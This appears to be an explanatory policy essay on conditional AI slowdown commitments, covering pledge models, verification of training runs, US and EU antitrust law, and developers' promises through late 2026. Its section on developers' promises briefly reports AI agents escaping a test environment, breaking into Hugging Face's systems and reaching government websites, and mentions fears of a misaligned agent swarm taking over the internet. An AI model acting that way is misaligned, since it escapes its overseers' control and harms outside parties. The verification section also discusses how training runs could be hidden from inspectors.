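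This reasoning fails if both sides know which step is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate at that step, so neither has a reason to protect the agreement at the step before, and so on back to the start. An AI race could have such a last step, because a developer that expects its next training run to produce superintelligence may not care whether anyone will trust it afterwards. Its reputation could then stop restraining it just when the danger is greatest.

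Schelling points out that reputation also depends on publicity, because others must know both the original promise and what happened later. A party involved in many negotiations has more reputation to lose, so it can stake that reputation more convincingly. A developer that sells to many governments and businesses may be in that position if its customers care about its safety promises.

A developer can sometimes escape a promise by reinterpreting it. Schelling notes that parties who want to give ground without seeming to break a commitment try to find a way to justify reinterpreting it. A company that promises to wait for "adequate" safeguards can easily decide later that its existing ones are adequate. A promise to wait until a named auditor has completed a specified test would be much harder to explain away.

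### A model of voluntary pledges

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled pledges backed by sanctions. In their main example, two developers race with the speeds (1.5 for unsafe development and 1 for safe) and earnings per round later used in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. As in that experiment, an unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains. But here each developer takes safety precautions either throughout or not at all, the prize is worth 10,000, and a safe developer needs about 100 rounds to finish the race.

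Before the race, each of the two developers can pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that pledges but races anyway may face a sanction that slows it down, while one that openly refuses to pledge faces none. The sanction comes either from the other developer, which slows itself down too by imposing it, or from an institution outside the race.

The model has a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Their strategies include keeping a pledge, breaking one, refusing to pledge, and punishing those who break theirs. Players who punish also race against anyone who refuses to pledge.

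If an unsafe winner has a 50% chance of disaster, then by the paper's formulas two safe developers each earn an average of 51 per round, including their share of the prize, and two unsafe ones each earn 38.5. An unsafe developer earns 76.2 against a rival that stays safe whatever the other developer does. If the rival will be safe only under a mutual pledge, a developer that refuses to pledge earns 38.5 instead of 76.2. One that makes and keeps the pledge earns 51, minus a small cost for arranging it.

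The paper compares this system with having no rules and with punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it made a pledge.

| Chance of disaster | Best for the two developers | No rules | Sanctions for all unsafe developers | Pledges, with sanctions for breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Too much safety if sanctions are cheap and strong | Mostly unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Often unsafe if sanctions are costly to impose | Safer, especially with efficient sanctions |
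| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Pledges do better than having no rules when the risk is in the middle range, and better than sanctions on all developers when the risk is low. If sanctions are costly to impose, pledges can also do better than sanctions on all developers in the middle range. A regulator doesn't need to know the true risk, because developers that expect to gain from racing can refuse to pledge.

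The effect of peer sanctions depends heavily on how much they slow the punisher. In one version, the sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7. In another, the cheat slows by the same amount but the punisher stops completely, and some cheats can then survive in the population. Institutional sanctions avoid this problem, and Han and colleagues found that pledges had broadly similar benefits under them.

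The claim that strict rules can produce too much safety depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk and harms nobody else. If a disaster could kill millions of other people, unsafe development would be the better outcome over a much smaller range of risks, if any. A developer's freedom to refuse the pledge would then be a serious weakness. The model also assumes that others can identify a broken pledge and impose the sanction.

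### What outsiders can verify

An imperfect inspection can still make a promise believable. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 40% likely to be holding back, and an inspection clears an honest rival 90% of the time and a cheating one 10% of the time. A clean report then raises the developer's confidence to 86%. That is more than it needs if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and more than the 81% it needs if the chance is 12%. If the inspection instead clears a cheating rival half the time, a clean report raises confidence only to 55%, which is enough at a 20% chance of catastrophe but not at 12%.

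Computing hardware is the easiest thing to observe from outside. A data center that can train the most advanced models needs large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can reveal much of this without the owner's consent, but they can't show whether a company is using its chips to train a new model or to serve customers. A promise not to build more capacity is therefore easier to verify than a promise to delay a training run.

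An inspector needs access to chips or records to check the training run itself. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could compare these with the developer's records, while the authorities tracked chips to prevent anyone from stockpiling them secretly. The owner must not be able to disable the snapshots, and the records may contain valuable secrets. Better training methods would also make inspection harder, because they would allow smaller runs, which are easier to hide among ordinary work.

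Proving that a developer has no secret run is harder than confirming the details of one it has disclosed. Suppose a developer has 20 data centers and one hosts a secret run. Inspecting five at random would find the right site 25% of the time. Six rounds of inspections, each with a new random choice of five sites, would find it 82% of the time if the run stayed in one place. But they would miss a run at a twenty-first site that the inspectors didn't know about.

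Outsiders know least about models that developers use only internally. A public release shows what a company could do some time earlier, and the longer the company waits to release a model, the larger the lead it can hide. Embedded evaluators can see more, but only if the company gives them access to every relevant project. As of 2026, the most informative checks on training and internal models still depend largely on the developer's consent. Refusing these checks is some evidence that a developer's promise of restraint isn't credible, although the developer may also be protecting its trade secrets or security.

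*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an online essay about promises between future AI systems, describes two problems that also apply to companies. A party could change something important elsewhere before letting others inspect it, and a more capable party might hide its intentions from a less capable inspector. The essay suggests that parties may be more willing to accept a central verifier if it checks promises but doesn't punish those who break them. The verifier would still be worth having only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than it cost to run.

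### The price of binding oneself

A developer that binds itself to hold back will be worse off if its rival races anyway. In the example with a 20% chance of catastrophe, it gets −2.60 instead of the −1.80 it would get by racing too. If the rival is 20% likely to hold back without a binding promise from the developer, racing is worth −1.64 to the developer. Binding itself is worth more if the promise makes the rival at least 37% likely to hold back. At a 12% chance of catastrophe, the promise would have to raise the rival's likelihood of holding back from 20% to 54%.

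New facts can also make a promise unnecessarily expensive. Suppose a developer has committed to a year's delay at a cost of 5 per month. If there is a 25% chance that researchers will show after three months that the model is safe, the expected cost of unnecessary delay is about 11. A fixed promise can also become too weak. A limit on computing power may become inadequate if new methods make smaller training runs dangerous, yet a developer could still point to its compliance.

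Two parties can bind themselves to incompatible positions. Schelling imagines a buyer and seller bargaining by letter who each sign a final offer before receiving the other's, making a sale impossible. Similarly, one government might ban any AI agreement without on-site inspections while another bans foreign inspectors. Neither could then compromise without changing its law, even if both would have preferred a compromise to a race.

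An escape clause reduces these risks, but Schelling warns that having a way out weakens the commitment. A clause that lets a developer decide for itself whether the facts have changed gives its rival little assurance. An independent auditor could decide instead, or the promise could expire after a few months unless the developer renewed it. A limited penalty also leaves some flexibility. With a penalty of 0.40, the developer has reason to break its promise only if racing becomes worth at least 0.40 more to it than holding back.

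## How competition law treats agreed and unilateral restraint

Competition law, called antitrust in the US, can allow an AI developer to delay a training run on its own but prohibit it from agreeing with rivals to do the same. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, so it generally doesn't apply to a developer that postpones a run by itself. If five rivals agree to postpone theirs, they may have formed a cartel, even if the delay would benefit all five and the public.

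The law therefore obstructs developers most where they most need an agreement. In an assurance game, one developer can go first and its rivals can each decide to follow. This is legal, because American courts don't infer an agreement merely from companies watching and copying one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody follows, so developers need to exchange binding promises, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers such exchanges.

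### Can rivals lawfully agree to pause?

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, examines the conditional pause that Anthropic raised in its June essay. Once a court finds an agreement, it applies one of two tests. It judges most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without hearing any justification.

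A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could easily class it as a limit on output. Much may depend on the exact terms. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would look much more favorably on the joint research promise, but that promise leaves every developer free to race.

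Winning the argument over which legal test applies might not be enough. In 1978 an engineering association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, but developers can't count on that.

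The legal risk also depends on how the commitment is designed. In Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, a signed agreement between developers raises a great deal of concern, unlike a voluntary pause under public pressure, which raises little. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, according to Felstead, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work, so the contracts function like a joint restraint. Verification, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating make a promise believable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

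Even a small chance of losing in court can deter a developer from joining an agreement to delay. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. In the earlier six-developer example, each developer gains 7 if all six delay. Suppose the delay costs their customers 12 in total, and there is a 20% chance that a court finds it illegal and awards damages of 36. A developer that expected to pay a sixth of the damages would subtract 1.2 from its gain, but one that feared paying all of them would subtract 7.2, which is more than it gains, and refuse to join.

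Felstead concludes that current law might give Anthropic's lawyers good reason to advise against an agreement, even if developers could verify each other's pauses. He wants a narrow legal mechanism for safety agreements, not a general exemption.

### A promise addressed to rivals

A public conditional promise falls between a lone decision and an agreement.

| How the restraint comes about | Agreement between rivals? | Main legal risk in the United States |
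|---|---|---|
| One developer delays whatever its rivals do | No | Little |
| One developer publicly promises to delay if its rivals do | Not unless a rival accepts | A federal case for inviting collusion; use of the promise as evidence of an agreement |
| Developers sign separate contracts with the same auditor | Arguably | A court treats the linked contracts as a joint restraint |
| Developers sign a pause agreement | Yes | Per se illegality and triple damages |
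| A statute orders every developer to pause | No | Little |

Section 1 doesn't cover an offer that nobody accepts. But Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that invited a rival to collude, even when the rival did nothing. One was Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts and had a single competitor. In 2004, its chief executive told analysts on a conference call that Valassis would stop undercutting the competitor but would resume the price war if the competitor didn't reciprocate. The FTC alleged that he had given far more detail than investors needed, and Valassis settled in 2006. Because such cases nearly always end in settlements, courts have said little about the limits.

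"We will slow down if our rivals do" has the same form as Valassis's offer. The FTC would be most likely to object if a developer told particular rivals how long a delay it wanted, when they had to respond and what it would do if they refused. Anthropic's June statement is much vaguer, with no length or date, and it appears in a public policy essay whose readers include legislators with a legitimate interest in what would make a pause possible. The statement is probably not a strong target for the FTC, but adding the details needed to make it a usable commitment would also make it look more like an offer to collude.

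Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by taking a first step unconditionally, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. Holland & Knight notes that this step requires no coordination. Developers can also make their promises depend on what their own model can do instead of on a rival's conduct. Or they can direct the condition at the government, by saying that they would support a law slowing everyone down. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, companies have generally been free to lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition, but this freedom doesn't cover a private slowdown while they wait for the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also advises companies to share as little commercially sensitive information as possible and keep making their own decisions. Private talks about release dates would undo much of the benefit of a careful public statement.

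### When rivals answer in public

If rivals reply to a conditional promise, a plaintiff can argue that the exchange was an agreement. Four consumers made this argument on September 18, 2026, in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and alleges a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

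According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, but they call the companies' cooperation a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They also say a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable.

The complaint contains only the plaintiffs' allegations, and some of them look weak. Agreeing that the industry should slow down isn't the same as agreeing to delay a particular model, and letting evaluators in doesn't by itself limit anyone's output. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which is more awkward for the companies. How much that matters depends on whether they discussed security threats or the pace of development.

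The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's remark that some talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept this reasoning, a developer that openly asks for permission to coordinate will be worse off in a later lawsuit than one that says nothing.

### Lawful routes to joint restraint

The safest route is legislation. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Developers would not have to trust each other's promises either. As of late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Congress had passed none of several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

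One of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its sponsors were still revising it in November to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Those duties don't include a slowdown, so they give developers no legal cover for agreeing on one.

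The government could also bring developers together to write a common standard. The closest thing so far is the accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly concerned with internal and external safety audits. Official encouragement would not make an agreement on pace legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does guarantee that certain joint research ventures and standards bodies are judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, but Holland & Knight describe its protection as only partial.

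A third possibility is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described to it. Stanley Woodward, who oversaw the department's antitrust work, invited AI developers with concerns to come and talk. But Just Security points out that in late 2024 the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they began asking for views on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity.

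A letter would give developers limited protection, because it is only a statement of what the Justice Department intends. Courts may find the department's view persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. Approval would also be easier to get for some plans than for others. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq notes that this precedent fits the sharing of model vulnerabilities and incident reports much better than an agreement on training or release dates.

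Only Congress can create a true exemption. A March 2026 Lawfare article suggested modeling one on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an AI exemption to military legislation. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for broad protection, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

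In mid-November, antitrust specialists were still discussing an exemption as a proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked specialists about it for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most who answered opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One argued that neither courts nor agencies should weigh lost competition against safety, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so. The specialist also worried that an exemption written by Congress could become obsolete as the technology changed.

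### The European rule

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements that affect competition there, wherever the companies are based, and it expressly mentions agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The case involved no price fixing. The carmakers had held back a technology that would have made their products cleaner. AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology, but they would still be limiting technical development.

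Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A short pause needed for testing might qualify more easily than an open-ended limit on progress. Article 101 also covers looser coordination, which the treaty calls concerted practices. A genuinely public statement by one company is usually lawful, but under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a series of public replies from competitors may amount to coordination. Developers that answer one another's calls for a slowdown therefore have some reason to be careful in Europe too.

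### Who would gain from an exemption

Developers disagree about whether they need new legal protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman saw no need for OpenAI to wait for a waiver. Their positions are closer than they sound because they concern different actions. A company can improve its own testing without an exemption, as Altman says, but Amodei's plan raises a legal problem because it involves several companies agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

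Critics fear that an agreed slowdown would protect the companies already in the lead. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone, the Associated Press reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A specialist who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

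How well this criticism applies depends on whom the slowdown binds. If only the leaders slow down, companies outside the agreement can catch up, and in the six-developer example they gain more than the signers do. The leaders benefit much more if the rules also bind smaller rivals, because their lead lasts longer and they can save money on the race while still selling their existing models. A large company could also afford costly audits more easily than a new one. But a slowdown that leaves out fast-moving rivals may do little for safety, so the rule that best protects the public could also best protect the incumbents. This is a good reason to have a legislature or regulator set the limits, with smaller developers represented, instead of letting the leading companies write them under an exemption.

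## What AI developers have promised and done, 2023 to 2026

Congress hasn't limited how fast companies may build more capable models, so restraint in the United States still depends mostly on what developers promise and whether they do it. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 weakened their written safety policies so that they could do less if their rivals did less. But later in 2026 both companies took costly steps without waiting for anyone else.

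The table lists the main promises, with the developers' own words in quotation marks.

| Date | Developer | Promise | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | To "stop competing with and start assisting" another project | A safety-conscious rival getting close to AGI first |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Its models' abilities and its own safeguards |
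| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards for dangerous models, although "we may adjust our requirements" | Its models' abilities and its rivals' safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No pause if it lacks a significant lead | Its safeguards and its rivals' progress |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | Other leading developers verifiably doing so |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | "Unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators | Nothing |
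| September 2026 | OpenAI | "We will do the same" | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | To delay a training run by at least six weeks | Its own view of its security and alignment |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Support for common limits on capability | A shared measure and other developers' agreement |

### Promises that depend on the model

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own requirements for security and release, and Anthropic promised to pause or delay new models whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for their level. This was a capability-triggered commitment that depended very little on what rivals did. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

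In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time under the policy, after evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. No law required it to do so. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had dropped another part of the 2023 promise. Anthropic had said it would define ASL-4, including detailed tests for warning signs, before it trained an ASL-3 model. When it released Opus 4, it had published general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, which few outsiders were likely to read.

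Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a case for letting companies revise such promises. He compares the promises to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. Waiting for mature research on AI risk could take decades. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, suggests that critics should focus less on how rigorous the policies are and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the questions the policies leave open.

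Revising a safety policy over time is a reasonable way to learn about a new danger, but a rival can't rely on a promise that its maker may rewrite before the dangerous model arrives. California's safety law hasn't solved the problem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the framework contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally.

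### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Such a promise could make a race less dangerous, because a company that will join the winner has less to fear from losing. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to AGI, so it can keep competing by judging that no rival qualifies.

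In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous models, to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* describes this as a major change from the previous framework, under which OpenAI would not release any model above medium risk. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

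If every developer adopted a clause like this, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 41%, and that release would allow the other four to relax their safeguards too.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and grade itself against them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, accepts his reasoning but finds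 it more worrying than hypocrisy would be, because the company that cared most about safety had a sound argument for removing its own constraint.

Kaplan's argument doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced its promise with one that depends on having a large lead rather than on rivals holding back. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause that requires a large lead would seldom apply.

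Anthropic's June statement came closer to a true conditional commitment, since the company said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. That objection is strong if every rival has to slow down, but much weaker if only some of them must. Anthropic could answer it by stating how many rivals would have to slow down.

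### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The signers included Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics immediately replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The signers made no promise about their own conduct, but they showed one another how many insiders wanted a slowdown, which matters in an assurance game because each player is willing to cooperate only if it expects the others to.

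That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. The pause came almost a month before Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

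Amodei's one unconditional promise was to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

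Altman answered the same day. He called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but didn't say what his own company would do. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported a slowdown as long as no small group of organizations controlled it.

Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) describes a longer reply from Altman on September 14. He said that the safety policies companies had written years earlier dealt with the release of finished models and did too little to address what could go wrong during development. He said OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case before any reinforcement learning run (training by reward and penalty) that it expects to make a model much more capable. He added that progress should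 be slower than it could be, and that every leading developer had to meet this standard.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links the pause to another series of security failures. One agent had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Other agents had entered government websites without permission. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause was over.

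On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later credited the accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The signers did not agree to limit the pace of training, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

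Anthropic first disclosed its own delay to investors on October 26, in the risk section of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It said it had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for a new frontier model in order to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. The delay was to last more than a month. Amodei announced it publicly on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading. By then the planned delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and he gave better alignment as a reason alongside better security.

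*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement, in which he stresses that no incident had forced the decision to pause pretraining. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it could then meet. If Anthropic isn't satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run models, and is moving more than 100 others. It has started requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters that few people can access. Small-scale research continues.

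If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. New models also earn money for only a short time. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter, and six weeks is nearly a quarter of six months. The loss may be much smaller than these fractions suggest, because a company can make up some of the time later and use its chips for other work while it waits.

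The delay looks modest next to the company's recent speed. METR, the testing organization, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks and still achieve about 1.8 times as much over the year as it did the year before. Six weeks is also 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

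On November 30, Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work are exempt. The wait gives staff time to study the new model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, from every leading developer.

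Anthropic kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It has put further general releases of frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better. Amodei says that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and likely lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

### What outsiders can check

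Tech Trenches makes the most damaging criticism of the delay, that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and has not said that anyone will check.

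A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one group of models and might need its chips for later stages of training anyway. In that case Anthropic would give up little by delaying, so rivals would learn little from it.

Others defended the announcement. One commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and another thought faking one would lose Anthropic too much trust for very little gain. The prospectus is better evidence, because a company that misleads investors in one risks being sued. Tech Trenches acknowledges this risk and accepts that something did change. It is therefore fairly likely that Anthropic postponed a training run, but much less certain that the postponement was a sacrifice.

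The stock market reaction also doesn't show whether the delay cost Anthropic anything. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors had known about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes.

Embedded evaluators could answer most of these questions by comparing the company's plans with what it did. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated the increase in speed at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic let them publish this, although it gave critics an obvious argument against the company. It also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

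thezvi calls the evaluators an excellent commitment by both Anthropic and OpenAI, but thinks it has not entirely survived contact with reality. The companies do let evaluators in, without giving them the full access of an employee, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. This may be a good reason to restrict what evaluators publish. It is a weaker reason to restrict what they see, since employees see the same secrets every day.

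### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, eight days before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where a lower figure means better prediction.

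Pachocki also published OpenAI's own pretraining figures, which companies usually keep secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that they fell on a logarithmic scale from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. He admitted that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

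The disclosure was unilateral, but the limits would be conditional on both a model's measured ability and other developers' consent. If rivals published similar figures, each could see roughly how fast the others were moving, which makes an agreement to pace development easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, perplexity depends on the text an AI model is predicting. OpenAI used its own private code, so outsiders can't check its results, and developers with different data and methods can't easily compare their results. The measure also doesn't capture abilities that models gain after pretraining.

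Pachocki's proposal lacks much of what a usable conditional promise needs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not say which safety milestone would allow developers to continue, how anyone would measure it or who would verify the result. The article mentions no response from any other developer.

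Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated the proposal's main idea on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They also complained that they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. They named no date, number or enforcer. Amodei's essay may have affected the timing of their post, but it can't have caused the proposal, because OpenAI had published the substance of it the week before.

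### Did rivals follow?

Anthropic's first moves have drawn more matching words than matching acts.

| Anthropic's step | Matching words | Matching acts by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy, 2023 | Other leading developers published similar policies | Some testing and safeguards, but OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their policies later |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same that day; the White House accord advocated similar steps | OpenAI let evaluators in, with less access than an employee has |
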